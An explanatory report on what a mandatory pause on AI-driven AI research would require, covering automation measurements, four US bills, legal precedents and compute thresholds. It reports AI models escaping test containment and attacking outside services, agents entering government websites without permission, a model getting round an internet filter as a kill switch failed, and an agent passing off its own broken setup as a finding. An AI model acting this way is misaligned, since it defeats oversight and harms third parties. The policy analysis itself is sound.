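# What a mandatory pause on AI-driven AI research would require in practice

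## How AI systems do AI research, and what a pause would act on

AI-driven AI research is work to make AI systems more capable in which AI systems write the code, design or run the experiments, or choose what to try. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do a growing share of their research this way. A pause would be a temporary, legally binding halt to specified parts of that research, and some legislators want governments to have the power to order one. People who work on AI disagree about whether a pause is the right tool and about how much AI is speeding up the field.

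Many worry that AI-driven research will end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. A pause order written in late 2026 would instead apply to a research process in which people and AI agents share most of the steps.

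### From an idea to a new model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's output. Running a finished model is called inference, which developers do for customers (external inference) and for their own purposes (internal inference). Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. People measure compute in operations (FLOP) for a single training run and in chip-hours for a company's total use.

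Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if the hardest documents came last in training. Testing this requires software that ranks the documents by difficulty and feeds them to the model in that order. A few years ago the researcher would have written it. Now the job usually goes to a research agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step research tasks with little or no human direction, and the researcher reads the results.

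The team then runs small experiments, training some small models with the change and some without, and compares the results. Many ideas fail at this stage. The team tests the rest at a larger size, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Agents are strong at this kind of work when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't indicate how much faster real training gets, but it is a fair way to compare models with each other and with people.

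If the idea survives, it goes into a large training run along with many others. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. This takes a great many chips for a long time, and people decide when to start. Agents help keep the run going. Anthropic describes a case in which training jobs began failing by the tens of thousands after an ordinary software upgrade. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible, a task that would normally have taken two or three days.

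Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. He also notes that the usual measure of pretraining does not depend on this stage. An order that defined "training" as pretraining would therefore fail to cover much of the training that makes a model useful for research.

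The developer then tests the model for skill, dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and uses it internally, sometimes before any customer has it. The new model writes the code for the next idea. This makes the process a loop, because a better model can speed up the search for a still better one.

People still have their clearest advantage at the start of the research loop, in choosing what to try. Anthropic tested this by collecting 129 moments from work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The judge preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred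 the models' choices only about 20% of the time. So the models had become decent at avoiding researchers' mistakes but were still some way short of matching their good decisions.

Agents have also run a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between a known floor and ceiling. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

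### How far automation has gone

The most direct figures come from Anthropic and cover only Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully on its own.

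Anthropic produced this estimate by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories, broad and narrow. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the level of automation. Anthropic's product was therefore estimating its own importance, and the rise since February is probably more informative than the exact level.

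Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR writing in a personal capacity, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as compact as the old.

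AI systems do less well in outside tests on open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades them as it would grade an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of general capability. In the previous round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models of October met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, so they are an imperfect stand-in for work inside a frontier developer, but mistaking a broken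 set-up for a discovery would matter there too.

None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Faster staff speed up progress only to the extent that staff time was limiting it. Under Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding were half the work and became eight times faster, the whole would go about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the overall speed. Anthropic has already met one such limit, since people there cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Even when an agent designs experiments quickly, running them still requires chips.

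Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress. Anthropic once estimated that this would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research takes that to mean about a 40-fold speed-up of labour, which it finds hard to believe. Redwood's own guess is about 5-fold, and it reads a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8-fold. With estimates this far apart, people can disagree about whether the same productivity data show an emergency or a modest boost.

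METR had deep access to Anthropic's data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. By contrast, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The results may differ partly because the two groups had access to different models. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased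 internal models are included.

### Five things an order could freeze

A government that wanted to halt this loop could take hold of it at several places.

- It could forbid training runs for a successor model, one meant to be more capable than the developer's current best. Small experiments and coding would carry on, and untested ideas would pile up for the day the order lapsed.
- It could cap the research compute that goes to making models more capable. This bites on experiments, which agents can now design faster than chips can run them. The categories would matter a great deal. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), reported that in one week AI-driven work took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and safety work about 6%.
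- It could restrict which models may do research, for instance by keeping a new model out of capabilities research for a set time after training. Customers might still use the model. The developer could not use it to build the next one.
- It could limit the agents' autonomy by requiring human approval for certain actions, such as launching an experiment. People would then have to keep up with the agents, and reviewing code is already a bottleneck.
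- It could stop publication of research results that AI produced. The developer that found a result would lose little by this, and the main effect would be on everyone else who might have used it.

Most of these can serve either a pause, which is meant to stop a named activity until a date or a condition is met, or pacing, which slows progress to a chosen speed. Pacing aims to let work continue as long as safeguards keep up with it. A compute cap, for example, pauses work if it is set at zero and paces it if set at half of current use. Kaplan describes one version of pacing, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which developers adopt common limits on measured capability, and each commits not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone.

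### Who wants what

The broadest statement so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a halt or for anyone to use the tools yet. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only if done internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

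IFP examined the letter's claims one by one and was more doubtful. It accepts that automation is advancing quickly but finds the evidence for a general speed-up weak. It thinks even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, or that a shortage of data might limit progress. Skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might also not transfer to messier ones. If these doubts are right, a pause could delay new medicines and economic growth for little gain in safety. IFP would rather prepare now and act only if automated research crosses a carefully set danger threshold. Government would then encourage companies to move people and compute from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing models.

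Anthropic answers doubters that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Even if agents never learn to choose problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The essay also cites a July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier developer, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination, but writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei thinks an extra year or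 two would be very valuable now that models are capable enough for researchers to study what goes wrong. The same argument for delay made little sense to Amodei in 2023, when there was less to study.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, comes closest to calling for a mandatory pause. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until the research to make it safe exists. Brakel also calls for binding independent oversight, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. The AI Futures Project is relevant here mainly for its forecasts. Mowshowitz interprets METR's findings as showing that progress is several months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, which would leave little time to build the systems a pause would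 need.

Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to slow or pause its own if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Somebody would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

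## The legal order: who issues it, whom it binds and what it says

A binding order would have to state those choices in terms a court could enforce. It would need an official with the authority to issue it, a definition of the companies it binds, a list of forbidden and exempt acts, a penalty, and a route of appeal. Members of the US Congress drafted four bills in 2026 that supply some of these parts. None has become law, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

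### The four bills

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced 23 September 2026 | Planned as of 29 September, with only a summary released | Introduced 23 July, in committee | Introduced |
| Who would act | Congress directly, then a new Department of AI | A new federal agency | Secretary of Homeland Security | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
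| What it would freeze | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and any system with a "precursor" trait | Models that improve themselves or rewrite their own controls | A particular model, after an incident | Nothing |
| Until when | The pause ends once the department has its staff and rules | Until safeguards exist and the agency approves | No end date | Not applicable |
| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison, dissolution of the company | Criminal penalties for staff | $20 million per day | None |

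Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest bill on 23 September. MeriTalk dates the introduction to 3 September, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called the bill "forthcoming" that day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on less extreme systems. The pause would start immediately, and afterwards any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from a new department, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

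The 10²⁵ threshold measures the size of a training run, but research agents do much of their work in far smaller experiments. A developer could argue that the order allows those experiments, and an enforcer could reply that an experiment meant to improve a large system counts as work on that system. The end condition is also loose, since the department would never be fully staffed if Congress never funded it properly.

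Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, liken the 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress covering only recursive self-improvement.

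Representative Ro Khanna's proposal is closer to that idea. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), which describes a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) both treat the bill as not yet introduced. It would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that, without human involvement, rewrites its own main goals or the controls that contain it and shut it down. A new agency would license both training and deployment and place auditors inside frontier developers. It would be a crime for employees to disable safeguards or logging, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The reported summary includes no test for when a model is improving itself and no indication of how much human involvement would exempt a project from the ban.

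Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to the bill-tracking page PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Of the bills with published text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the clearest procedure for an emergency order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident counts if a model does any of the following:

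- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage

The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off its users or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, and the government would verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

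This would be a weak tool for pausing research. Stopping a model would also end its use as a research agent, but the developer could continue the research with another model. The bill binds only companies that sell access to their AI and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of compute. A company that kept its best model private and sold nothing would not be covered unless the Secretary widened the definitions, which the bill allows once a year.

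The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied to the event that prompted it. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment.

Under the bill, a company would owe up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency-order provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Defying an order for a year could therefore cost up to $7.3 billion. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports the larger fine as $20 million per violation, but the bill's text supports the per-day figure in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

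The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists as introduced, would only collect information. Some developers let NIST test their models before release under written agreements. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much of the work of building the model was done by AI and how much of that work no human had reviewed. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research on its own. A developer could avoid these requirements by not signing. Still, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the government has no reliable way to track these capabilities now, and anyone defending a pause in court would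 need evidence of them.

### One definition and three cases

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one with both a published definition and a ban based on it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes the text, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, and lists six "precursor" traits. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, including for internal use. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

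The bill's self-improvement trait concerns what a system can do, regardless of how people use it. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer asks a coding assistant for a script that loads training data, then reads the script and merges it. Few people would call this self-improvement, because a person chose the task and checked the work. But if the assistant runs on a model that could also automate research, the bill forbids the model, even if people only use it to check spelling.

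Suppose an agent rewrites the low-level code that chips use to multiply large tables of numbers, and training becomes 20% faster. The next model will be cheaper to build. The current one may also be cheaper to run for customers, which is ordinary cost-cutting. If this agent could only tune chip code, the question would be whether a 20% gain "greatly" accelerates research, and the definition sets no numerical threshold.

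In the third case, an agent chooses the data, size and schedule for a successor model's training run, and a manager approves the budget. This is the clearest example of what the sponsors want to stop, and the word "automate" describes it well. Khanna's wording is a weaker fit because the agent is improving a different model, so a defence lawyer could argue that nothing has improved itself.

One frontier model could do all three jobs, and the Sanders–Casar definition would then treat them alike. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which Reason takes to mean that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A drafter could fix the overreach by banning acts instead of capabilities. The engineer could then continue, the agent designing a training run would have to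 stop, and chip code would need an explicit rule. Such a ban is harder to enforce, because an inspector can test what a model can do but needs the company's records to learn what it did.

Physical targets are easier to define. A bill that Senator Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Officials can recognise a building site, but developers would continue their research on the chips they already have.

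### Powers that already exist

The executive branch has already restricted AI models without a new law. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over their hacking abilities. US export law lets Commerce require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the country. It doesn't forbid Americans to do research, but frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, so a strict licence rule could disrupt internal use of a model. Companies would also find such a rule harder to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law they ordinarily use to challenge agencies.

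The Defense Production Act of 1950 fits less well. It lets the president require companies to fill defence orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A government lawyer might argue that the president could therefore allocate chips away from capabilities research. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to get things made, and the president can control the general civilian supply of a material only after finding it scarce and essential to defence. The Act has been more useful for gathering information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

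Emergency economic powers are poorly suited to pausing domestic research. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and can then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president could use this power to stop a foreign investor or customer, but using it to order American engineers to stop using American chips would stretch the Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so a government would be unwise to count on courts reading it broadly.

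The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand measures against a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 2(8) would be an obstacle to a research pause, because it exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. Read broadly, this exemption would let a developer use an unreleased model as a research agent indefinitely.

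Two of the Act's provisions could support a narrower reading. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to manage risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also covers a company's own use of it, but only within the EU. An American developer doing its research in California could therefore argue that this definition doesn't cover it either. The Commission's main leverage would then be the developer's access to European customers.

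### The 2010 drilling moratorium

A company's best legal argument would depend on who ordered the pause. If the president relied on an old statute, the company would argue that Congress never clearly granted such a large power. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about limits on power-plant emissions. If an agency acted under a new statute, the company would argue that the agency had not justified its decision. Courts strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", and an earlier emergency halt to an industry shows how that can happen.

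On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in more than 500 feet of water. He relied on a law that allows the department to suspend offshore work that threatens serious harm. The order stopped work on 33 exploratory wells and froze new permits. Oil production continued at existing wells, as did drilling in shallow water.

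Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied the rigs by ship, and other companies sued. On 22 June, in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction. He found that the department's safety report, which dealt with a disaster on one rig, didn't explain why every deepwater rig posed the same danger or why the danger began at 500 feet. The report also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations. An appeals court refused to let the government enforce the moratorium during its appeal.

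Salazar withdrew the order and issued another on 12 July, to run until 30 November. The new order covered rigs with particular kinds of blowout preventer, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, instead of defining the halt by depth, but it stopped largely the same rigs. It also came with a much longer account of the risks. Salazar lifted it early, on 12 October, though the department did not approve the first new deepwater well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011. Feldman held the department in contempt for evading the injunction, but an appeals court reversed that finding in 2012 because the injunction had not forbidden a new order.

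In July 2010 the Interior Department estimated that the drilling moratorium could eliminate about 23,000 jobs. The economist Joseph Mason estimated losses of about 8,000 jobs in the Gulf region and 12,000 nationally. A federal report in September estimated that the moratorium might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. This was lower than the Interior Department's estimate partly because rig operators had kept most of their crews.

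An agency that paused AI research above a compute threshold would face the questions Feldman asked about the 500-foot line. It would have to explain why the danger starts at that threshold and why one developer's accident justifies stopping the others. The Sanders–Casar pause would avoid this challenge because Congress itself would set the threshold, and courts do not review Congress for arbitrariness in the way they review agencies. The new department's later rules would be open to that review.

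### Constitutional challenges

Even an Act of Congress has to satisfy the Constitution. A criminal law must give fair warning of what it forbids, and the Sanders–Casar bill may not, because it defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason notes that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could risk prison for misjudging what a model might lead to. The bill's list of six traits would help the government defend the definition, but a defence lawyer could still argue that "greatly accelerate" is too vague. Limits on publishing research would also raise free-speech claims.

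The Kill Switch Act has a different weak point, which is that the Secretary would both decide whether a company had broken the law and set the fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. A developer facing a fine of $20 million a day would surely ask a court to extend that right to its own case.

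Companies would probably also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property. The main precedent on temporary halts is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. The Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, the landowners' argument that losing all use of their land, even temporarily, was automatically a taking. It held that courts should weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, though it also suggested that a moratorium longer than a year deserves special scepticism.

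That ruling would help a government defend a short pause, especially one that let developers keep serving customers on the same chips. But the Court reasoned that land regains its value when a moratorium ends. An AI chip left idle for 32 months could be several hardware generations behind, and a half-finished model might be worth very little. Developers could therefore argue that a temporary pause had caused a permanent loss. However, the Court has long held that owners of business equipment should expect more regulation than owners of land. The Sanders–Casar ban on possessing certain systems would be harder to defend as temporary, since a developer might have to delete a finished model. The government would then have to rely on its traditional power to destroy dangerous property without paying for it.

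## Freezing the training of successor models

The best-known way to pause AI development is to forbid training runs for successor models. A large run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it is easier to detect than an experiment on a small model. A pause order must also define which runs it forbids. A ban on training anything "meant to be more capable" than the developer's current best model would depend on the developer's intent, and nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Drafters have therefore mostly used the total number of computing operations a run will take, which a developer can calculate in advance.

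### Working out the size of a run

A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads in training. Using a parameter on one token takes a multiplication and an addition, so a prediction costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change costs about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

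6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That total is just above the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would reduce it to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, has published much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training the example model takes 12 times the upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so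 the agreement would ban training new models even at that scale. People could keep using existing models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a system called a Compute Pause Button. It notes that regulatory proposals often set a first ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The paper favors compute over capability tests as the trigger because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Officials can also act on a compute estimate before training begins.

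A fixed ceiling on training compute restricts developers less as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, in three years a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the ceiling, adjusting it when a model matches earlier results with less compute. They admit that researchers still have to work out which tests the panel should use. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

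### Further training and other gaps

Developers often keep training a finished model. Adding 5 per cent to the example model's training compute would take 6 × 10²³ operations, enough for another trillion tokens. Counted on its own, that is 6 per cent of the Sanders–Casar limit and below the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI's ban would start. Twenty such rounds would double the model's training compute without any one of them exceeding either threshold.

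The limit therefore has to apply to all the training a model has ever had, which would put the example at 1.26 × 10²⁵ after the first extra round. But if a model were already above the limit, a developer that trained it for another hour to fix a security flaw would break the law. The order would need to exempt small updates to released models and set a cumulative limit on those updates, or developers would use the exemption for further training.

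Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generating text is inference, which takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and a developer could argue that it isn't training. The developer could argue the same about text that an existing model generates to train the next one. A recital in the EU AI Act covers this second case by counting synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. An American order could copy that wording and add the attempts generated in reinforcement learning.

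Parameter count is a poor substitute for the number of operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time takes about as much compute to train as the model in the example. A limit on parameters would treat the two models very differently.

### What companies have halted so far

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training voluntarily in 2026, and the halts covered quite different things.

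OpenAI first halted some training after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI did not mention halting pretraining.

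Even this limited halt took a lot of engineering. Right after the break-in, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. The new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when there is an alert, staff must pause the run or test concerned unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

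In the second, broader halt, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Accounts of the reason differ. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) links the halt to agents that had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) cites OpenAI's incident report, which links the halt to a separate escape on 20 September. An internal research model had found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI's existing kill switch had failed. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

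OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new stop system that the company has since built. The system connects all the jobs in which a model produces output for research, including its attempts during reinforcement learning. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and it also stops the models if Control Room itself goes down. A government could use such a system to halt reinforcement learning, which cannot continue without new attempts. Cutting off output would not obviously stop pretraining, because the model learns from existing text and does not need to produce any output.

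Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Even so, Anthropic's CEO calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

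Outsiders could not tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend the same compute on their later training. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. If an order froze only pretraining, outsiders would have the same suspicion about every company it covered, and those companies could legally move the compute to reinforcement learning.

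*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted at the same time, if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid automation.

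The effect is small because experiments and coding continue during the six weeks. When the run starts, it uses better methods than it would have in November, and the resulting model makes up most of the lost time. The chips set aside for the run can also do other work in the meantime. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a developer's compute in which capabilities research takes 64%, and one pretraining run is only part of that share.

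On these figures, delaying dangerous capabilities by one day requires delaying pretraining by two to three weeks. At that rate, a six-month freeze would delay them by roughly 9 to 13 days. The rate would probably improve in a longer freeze that bound every developer, because researchers eventually need large runs to find out which of their ideas work at full size. Anthropic also had other aims for its six-week delay. If the company uses the time to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The estimate comes from a forecasting model built by a group that wants a much stronger pause, so the exact number of days is less reliable than the reason it is small.

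### Limits on measured capability

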